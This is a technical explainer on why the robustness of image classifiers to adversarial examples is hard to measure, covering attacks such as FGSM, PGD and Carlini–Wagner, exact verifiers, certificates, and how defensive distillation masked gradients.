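# Why robustness to adversarial examples is hard to evaluate

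## What robust accuracy is and why an attack can only bound it from above

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on these examples concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take an image's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Such a network can label almost every ordinary test image correctly and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave one of the first reports of this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the small change that raised a network's prediction error the most, and the resulting images could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

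A model is robust on an image if no allowed change to the image makes the model misclassify it. The model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images on which it is robust. Testers can try only some of the allowed changes, so they publish a measured robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. The measured figure can be much higher than the true one. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public ranking of robust models, describes robustness evaluation as often error-prone, with errors that make models look more robust than they are.

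The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, by moving every pixel value in the photograph up or down by 0.007. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, once GoogLeNet has converted the file to real numbers. Nobody would notice the change, but it switches GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

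### The threat model and the budget

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the image.

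The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works on a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, as cryptographers have long done. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

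Researchers limit the change by measuring it with a norm, a rule for the size of a list of numbers. An image is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the change δ is a list of the same length. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual choices. The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel a little.

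The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models at the commonly used budgets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, these are an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, it is an L∞ budget of 4/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 means that each colour value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

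These budgets are conventions. Carlini and Wagner grant that no norm matches human perception perfectly. If ε is too large, measuring robustness becomes meaningless, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues call norm limits a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them because they are exact and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic limits too. A robust accuracy has no definite meaning unless its norm and ε are stated.

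### Adversarial risk

A loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when a model with parameters θ does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial risk replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss the attacker could cause there:

R(θ) = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The maximum inside the brackets, called the inner maximisation, is taken separately for each image. If L is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then R(θ) is the share of images that the model mislabels under at least one allowed change, and true robust accuracy is 1 − R(θ). This share includes images that the model gets wrong without any attack, because δ = 0 is within the budget.

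Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their method of adversarial training on the same expression with a minimisation around it:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the worst-case loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which during training supplies the altered images the network learns from. Someone evaluating a finished model keeps θ fixed and has to solve only the inner maximisation.

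Carlini and colleagues give a second common measure, the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Both measures depend on these distances, since an image is robust at budget ε exactly when its nearest adversarial example is farther away than ε.

Testers can estimate an average from a few hundred or a few thousand random cases, but they can't reliably find a maximum this way. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. Testers can't try every allowed change either. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which gives up to about 10^3780 possible images around one photograph.

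### What the search climbs

The 0–1 loss is a poor guide for a search because it stays at 0 until the label flips and so gives no hint of which way to go. Attacks therefore maximise a smoother stand-in, which they compute from the network's logits. A logit z(k) is the raw score of class k, and the model answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

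p(k) = exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j), with the sum over all classes j

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the correct class y. The margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. Ties aside, it is positive exactly when the model answers wrongly.

If a three-class model gives a panda image logits of 5 for panda, 3 for gibbon and 0 for the third class, the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006, the cross-entropy is 0.13 and the margin loss is −2. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes for any image, so the new model has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the probability of gibbon for this image is now about 10^−87, which rounds to zero in single precision.

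That matters because of how cross-entropy changes with the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value:

∇CE = −(1 − p(y)) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇z(i), with the sum over the wrong classes i

When p(y) rounds to 1 and every other probability rounds to 0, the whole expression is zero and a search that follows it does not move. In the example, the margin loss still has a usable slope. The zero gradient is a small case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

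### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The reasoning comes from linear models. If a model's output is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. One ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes in 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. In a linear model with that many inputs, ε = 0.007 would shift the output by nearly 1,900 times the average weight size. Random noise is a bad way to search because random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With equal weights, they would typically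 shift the output by about 4 times the average weight size.

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear, so the slope at the original image may be a poor guide a few steps away. Carlini and colleagues note that FGSM was never meant as a strong test and advise against using it alone.

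Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(k+1) = Π [ x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(k), y)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step has left it. Under an L∞ budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to between 0 and 1. The attack increases the loss, although the method is named for descent, which is the same procedure with the sign reversed. Because the loss surface has many separate peaks, attackers usually run the attack from several random starting points within the budget. The image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

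Mądry and colleagues ran both attacks on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained adversarially at ε = 8/255. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% after 20 steps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. Within each dataset, the network and the budget stayed the same, and measured robustness fell because the search improved.

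Measured robust accuracy may stop falling as attacks get stronger. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This is good evidence, but mostly about what PGD can reach, since every run used the same method.

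Carlini and Wagner's attack asks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, with no budget fixed in advance. Requiring label t outright is hard for an optimiser to handle, so they minimise a sum of two terms (for the L2 norm):

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max( highest logit among classes other than t − z(t), 0 )

The term f is a targeted margin loss that reaches zero once no class scores above t. The constant c sets the weight given to producing a wrong label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and rarely flips the label. If c is too large, the search crosses the decision boundary too quickly and ends farther from the original image than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that still succeeds. When they compared objectives, they ran 20 rounds of binary search on c, with 10,000 gradient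 descent steps in each round.

They replace the image by ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. They also start from several random points, as in PGD. Of the seven versions of f they tried, the best gave results about three times as good as the worst. They report that the worst was cross-entropy, which earlier work had suggested most often. An attack's strength can therefore depend heavily on which function it optimizes, as well as on how many steps it takes.

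If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.4 from the original image, the nearest one is at 0.4 or closer, so the distance the attack outputs is an upper bound on the minimum distance. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the image counts as broken because 0.4 is within the budget.

### Surrogate risk and obscurity

All three attacks return some altered image, with no guarantee that it is the worst one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the resulting error a name. Write a(x) for the image that attack a produces from x. The surrogate risk is the average loss on those images:

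R̂(θ, a) = E [ L(θ, a(x), y) ]

and the model's obscurity to the attack is the difference between the true risk and the surrogate:

Obscurity(θ, a) = R(θ) − R̂(θ, a)

Obscurity is never negative, because no allowed image can have a higher loss than the maximum. A low surrogate risk can therefore mean either that the model has few adversarial examples or that this attack fails to find them.

Ordinary test error, measured on a fresh random sample, is an unbiased estimate. It is too high about as often as too low, its average over many samples is the true error, and a larger sample makes it more precise. On a given set of test images, however, an attack can only underestimate the risk, and therefore overestimate robust accuracy, because it may miss adversarial examples. Going from 100 images to 10,000 cuts the random sampling error to a tenth but does not correct the error from the examples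 the attack misses.

Nobody can compute obscurity directly, since the true risk is unknown, but a second attack can give a lower bound. If it finds a higher risk than the first attack, the obscurity to the first is at least the difference. Uesato and colleagues tried this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes by comparing the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They call the result far from conclusive, which seems right, because two quite different attacks agreed on almost every image but may still have missed the same adversarial examples.

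An attack bounds robust accuracy from above only if it respects the threat model. An image that exceeds the budget is not evidence about robustness within it, and an image with fractional pixel values may stop fooling the model when saved as a file. Carlini and Wagner counted successes only after rounding to whole pixel values, because their changes were often small enough for rounding to affect the result.

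Under those conditions, one successful attack proves that the model is not robust on an image, since anyone can measure the size of the change, run the model once and see the wrong label. If an attack fails, the model may still not be robust on that image, because another attack, or the same one with a different step size, might succeed. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Only a certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given image, can establish that, and it doesn't cover images outside the tested set.

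### A worked example with 100 images

Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. Attack A breaks 40 of them and attack B breaks 45. Both break 25 of the same images, so together they break 60. A verification program certifies 22 of the remaining 40.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Certificate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | breaks | breaks | none | not robust |
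| 15 | breaks | fails | none | not robust |
| 20 | fails | breaks | none | not robust |
| 22 | fails | fails | yes | robust |
| 18 | fails | fails | none | unknown |

At least 22 images are robust and at least 60 are not, so robust accuracy on this test set lies between 22% and 40%. If an attack broke a certified image, either the proof or the attack would contain a mistake.

A report that gave each attack its own column would show 60% for A and 55% for B. A careful reader might take the lower number as the worst case, and it would still be 15 points above the 40% that the same two attacks support. A real attacker does not have to choose one method for all images. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends taking the worst result for each image first and averaging afterwards, a procedure he calls attack bundling. If s(a, x) is 1 when the model survives attack a on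 image x and 0 when it does not, then

mean over x of [ min over a of s(a, x) ] ≤ min over a of [ mean over x of s(a, x) ]

Robust accuracy here is 40% against all the attacks together and 55% against the best single attack. Goodfellow shows that this gap can be almost 100 percentage points. If n attacks each break exactly one of n images, and no two break the same one, the best single attack gives a measured robust accuracy of 1 − 1/n, which is close to 100% for large n, even though the attacks together break every image. The same applies to restarts of PGD, since each restart is in effect another attack. Models that answer at random need more care, because an image that fools such a model once may not fool it again. Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered image that does best on average over repeated runs.

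In the example, the true adversarial risk is between 60% and 78%. The risk measured with attack A was 40%, so the model's obscurity to A is between 20 and 38 percentage points. Its obscurity to the two attacks together is between 0 and 18 points. The remaining uncertainty is entirely about the 18 unknown images. A third attack that broke just 5 of them would lower the upper bound on robust accuracy to 35%, but one that broke only images among the 60 already broken, even 30 of them, would not change either bound.

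## How hard the search is in theory and on networks small enough to solve exactly

The worked example ended with 18 images that neither the two attacks nor the verification program could settle. Computing the inner maximisation exactly would settle them. Nobody can do this for large networks, but some programs can do it for small ones, and comparing their results with those of a good attack shows how many adversarial examples the attack misses.

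### Why the maximum is hard to find

If a function is concave, so that its graph is a single dome, gradient steps lead to the top from any starting point. A neural network's loss is not concave in its input. Most of the networks in this section use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative intermediate values with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. The logits of such a network are linear within each of many small regions of input space and bend where a ReLU's input changes sign, so the loss can have many separate peaks.

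Two ReLUs are enough to trap a gradient attack. Suppose the input is one number, the attacker may change it by any δ between −1 and 1, and the margin loss is

2·ReLU(δ) + ReLU(−δ) − 1.5

At δ = 1 the loss is 0.5 and the model answers wrongly. When δ is negative, the loss rises towards δ = −1, but it reaches only −0.5 there and the model still answers correctly. PGD therefore succeeds only from a positive starting point. If there are n inputs of this kind and the loss becomes positive only when all of them end at 1, a random start succeeds with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 inputs.

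This toy problem is easy to solve by examining the inputs one at a time, but such a shortcut is unlikely to exist in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has any input that satisfies a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The search for an adversarial example under an L∞ budget has this form, because the budget limits each input separately and the attacker needs a wrong class's logit to exceed the correct one. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, for which none is known.

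The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The n clause values add up to n exactly when the whole formula is true.

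The proof must also force each input to be exactly 0 or 1. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(c − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + c), where c is a small constant, and require its value to lie between 0 and c. As printed, this step fails because every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement. Requiring the value to equal c repairs the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value. The repaired version also applies directly to the inner maximisation. With k inputs, the sum of the clause values and the added expressions can reach n + kc if and only if the formula has a solution, so maximising that sum is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

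Checking a proposed adversarial example takes a single run of the network, but a proof that none exists has to cover every allowed input. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex took 135 seconds to find an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of one input, and 5,880 seconds to prove that there was none within that distance of another.

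NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. A solver that tried every combination of on and off for 300 ReLUs would face 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays splitting a ReLU into its on and off cases for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues often saw that once it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the constraints fixed the rest. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) cautions that the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

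### How an exact solver works

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translate the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input x and output y, and suppose that x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The solver adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

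y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 1, the two settings of a reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly. Setting a = 0 gives y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, so y is 0, and y ≥ x then means x can't be positive. Setting a = 1 gives y ≤ x and y ≥ x, so y equals x, and y ≥ 0 then means x can't be negative.

The other layers of the network are already linear, and so are the L∞ budget and the condition that a wrong class beats the correct one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the input values are an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, that proof is a certificate of robustness for that image within the budget.

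Solvers avoid most of the 2ⁿ combinations by first allowing a to be a fraction, which makes the problem much easier but less exact. Suppose an attacker controls a number t between −1 and 1, and the margin loss is

ReLU(t) − ReLU(2t − 1) − 0.6

The loss's true maximum is −0.1, at t = 0.5, so the model is robust. With fractional a, the first ReLU's output can be as high as (t + 1)/2, which at t = 0.5 is 0.75 instead of the true 0.5. The solver then gets an upper bound of 0.15 on the loss. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't prove the model robust, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. If the first ReLU is off, the loss is at most −0.6. If it is on, its output is exactly t and the loss is at most −0.1. Both bounds are negative, which proves the model robust after one split. This procedure is called branch and bound, and it keeps splitting wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

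The solver needs no variable a for a ReLU that stays on, or stays off, for every allowed change to the image. Tjeng and colleagues therefore spend much of their effort on finding tight values of l and u. One of their MNIST networks had 48,064 ReLUs, but on average only about 312 could switch for a given image. Two smaller networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but because they were trained differently, about 121 could switch in the first and 546 in the second. Solving took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the first and 136 seconds for the second.

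### Attacks compared with exact answers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Their MNIST network had three layers, fewer than 100 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 97%. They attacked ten images, targeting all nine wrong labels for each. For every adversarial example the attack found, they used Reluplex to search for one closer to the original image, halving the range of possible distances until it was narrower than 0.001.

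Under the L∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on an ordinarily trained network and 81 of 90 on an adversarially trained one. In the finished searches, the attack found adversarial examples at average distances of 0.042 and 0.211, while the true minimum distances averaged 0.038 and 0.193. In both networks, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack found. An error of that size can change a robustness figure. For example, if the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.095 but the attack finds none closer than 0.106, a tester who allows perturbations of up to 0.1 wrongly counts the image as robust.

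In many cases the error was larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's result. This happened because gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the known answer corrected the search, but random steps did not help much. Carlini, Katz and colleagues also found that when the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for others on the same image, so trying more labels gives less protection against these errors than it might seem to.

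The same experiment gave good evidence for adversarial training as a defence. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, it raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can find closer adversarial examples in those cases. In 7 of the 35, however, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer.

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with an exact solver on whole test sets. The solver found an adversarial example for every image that PGD broke, and for others that PGD missed. Each row of this table is a separately trained network. All but the first come from certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

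| Network | ReLUs | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 400 | 0.1 | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 6,244 | 2/255 | 51.8% | 49.8–50.2% |
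| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results are ranges because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 networks, but by almost 10 percentage points on the MNIST network with a budget of 0.4.

PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues' explanation is that when adversarial examples exist only near the edge of the allowed region, gradient steps tend to reach one from only a small share of the possible starting points. They ran PGD from a single random start per image, so some of the failures might disappear with restarts. They also point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network whose adversarial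 examples lie just inside the budget. PGD would then make the network look far more robust than it is.

### Certificates without an exact search

A verifier can stop branch and bound before the first split and use only the relaxation, which replaces every ReLU with the looser linear constraints. If the loosened network can't be made to give a wrong answer, neither can the real one, so the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the image remains undecided. In the example with the loss bound of 0.15, this verifier would fail to certify a robust model.

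Relaxations can lose a lot of precision. On small MNIST networks, the best relaxation that Tjeng and colleagues compared certified less than half of the true minimum L∞ distance. A network robust up to 0.1, for example, would be certified only up to about 0.05. Certified training narrows the gap because it optimizes the network for the relaxation.

A low certified accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is weak, as an experiment by Tjeng and colleagues illustrates. Their exact solver often ran out of time on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, so it certified only 69.2% of test images. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Certified accuracy rose to 81.7%, but the share of images with a known adversarial example also rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.0%. The change made the network much easier to verify, with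 no sign that it made the network more robust.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a different model. The tester wraps the network in a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the label the network gives most often. If the network gives that label with probability p, greater than ½, under noise of standard deviation σ, then no change with an L2 norm below

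r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.64. The formula uses nothing about the inside of the network, so it works at any size for which the tester can afford the repeated runs.

The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius the tester can certify. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of about 3.8σ even if the true radius is larger. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network without noise.

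An L2 certificate also gives only a weak L∞ guarantee. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 colour values, a certified L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to an L∞ budget of about 2.3/255. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots L2 certificates beside accuracy under L∞ attacks and describes certificates as pessimistic by design. Certificates are generally pessimistic, but part of the gap between those curves comes from the different norms.

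The gap between certified and measured robust accuracy is easiest to interpret when both figures come from the same network, norm and perturbation budget. On Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 51.8%, and the best earlier relaxation certified 46.4%. The exact solver certified 49.8% and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which lowered measured accuracy to 50.2%. At least 3.4 of the original 5.4 points therefore came from the loose certificate, and at least 1.6 came from the missed examples.

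The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is much wider when the two figures come from different networks. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while the residual network in the table had a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Looseness in the certified bound can explain little of this gap, since PGD left the residual network with only 23.5% accuracy. Certified training had produced a weaker classifier, which mislabelled 73% of images even without an attack.

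Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, for a seven-layer convolutional network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from methods that limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input.

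The annual verification competition VNN-COMP shows roughly how large the networks are that verifiers now attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 sets. The 2026 networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the tools had about 100 seconds per problem. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes for each of its 18 problems. The organisers set problems of these sizes, but verifiers could run out of time on them and score nothing.

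### When a verifier is wrong

A certificate is a mathematical proof, but the computer that produces it rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 basic steps, they measured the accumulated rounding error, and if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, they rebuilt the equations from the original ones. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct.

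Even if the solver makes no rounding errors, its proof may not hold for the deployed network. Many verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every layer. Near a decision boundary, the two can give different labels. An attack may therefore succeed on a certified image even if the verifier and the attack code are both correct.

Ladner and colleagues faced this problem when they judged the 2026 competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove that a problem had no counterexample while another submitted one from just outside the allowed region, and the rules could count both answers as correct. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted counterexample through one fixed version of the software and put it in a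 separate class if the output met the condition only to within 10⁻⁴. A tool earned full points for such a counterexample, but it could not be used to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because that version of the software also rounds.

In the competition, a tool earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, and when tools disagree they look for a valid counterexample. A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Running strong attacks on certified images is an extra check that takes little compute and may expose one.

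### From small networks to large ones

For networks that no exact solver can handle, the main evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss is that Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times and the final losses clustered tightly. The local maxima they found lay far apart within the allowed region, so the runs were not all reaching the same point.

Similar final losses across PGD runs do not prove that any run came close to the true maximum. If the toy problem from the start of this section had 3,072 inputs, as a CIFAR-10 image does, PGD from a random start would leave about half of them at the wrong end. Over 100,000 starts, that number would nearly always stay between 1,400 and 1,670. The final losses would form a tight cluster with no outliers, all far below the maximum. Nobody has shown that trained networks behave like this, and the comparisons with exact answers suggest that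 small ones do not.

Restarts can also matter when the losses are similar, because robust accuracy depends on whether any run crosses the decision boundary. If a single run has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking an image, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs breaks it is about 86%. For example, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% under a 100-step attack without restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, so random sampling could explain a point or two of the difference, but probably not all of it.

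The exact comparisons support PGD, but only for a select group of networks. A solver finishes when few ReLUs can switch within the perturbation budget. The network is then nearly linear in that region, which also makes the search easy for gradient steps. In the 107,496-ReLU network for CIFAR-10, fewer than 2% of the ReLUs could switch around an average image. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, where more than 11% could switch, Tjeng and colleagues' solver left 3% of images undecided. PGD may do worse on the images and networks that solvers can't finish.

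On an ordinary adversarially trained network at a budget of 8/255, PGD with many restarts seems likely to overstate robust accuracy by a few points rather than tens. This estimate is extrapolated from much smaller networks, and the 10-point error on MNIST shows that it can fail when the budget is large. It also doesn't extend to defences that block or distort gradients, because neither comparison included one.

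## Attacks repeated on published defences that block the gradient

PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both follow the model's gradient, so a network can withstand them just because its gradient is zero, missing or misleading. Several published defences withstood them for that reason, mostly without their designers realising it. Other researchers discovered this by attacking the defences again under the threat model the designers had stated. They worked out what was blocking the gradient steps and found a way round it. Accuracy then collapsed, which showed that the adversarial examples had existed even when the earlier attacks failed to find them.

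### Defensive distillation

An early and influential case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a way to smooth a network's outputs. The defender trains a network with a modified softmax:

p(k) = exp( z(k)/T ) / Σ exp( z(j)/T ), with the sum over all classes j

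Dividing by the temperature T, a number above 1, makes the probabilities more even. The defender then relabels every training image with this network's probabilities and trains a second network of the same architecture on the new labels, again at temperature T. The defender sets T back to 1 when the second network is put to use.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They attacked 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeting all nine wrong labels for every image. With T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted FGSM.

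Papernot and colleagues attributed the result to small gradients. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. They reasoned that if the output hardly varies around an image, an attacker needs a larger change to flip the label. But they computed these gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, whose normal range ends near 10⁻³⁸, so most of the values were at or below the smallest size that could be stored accurately.

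The mathematical argument for defensive distillation, that a higher temperature T shrinks the slopes of the probabilities, assumes that the logits stay the same. But during training the network has to match its labels after the logits are divided by T, so it learns logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the defender sets T back to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax without being scaled down.

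In the panda example, multiplying the logits of 5, 3 and 0 by 100 changed no answers but made the cross-entropy gradient zero. The probability of gibbon, about 10⁻⁸⁷, is far below the smallest positive 32-bit number, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores it as 0. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient would not hurt it. But zero has no sign, so the search does not move.

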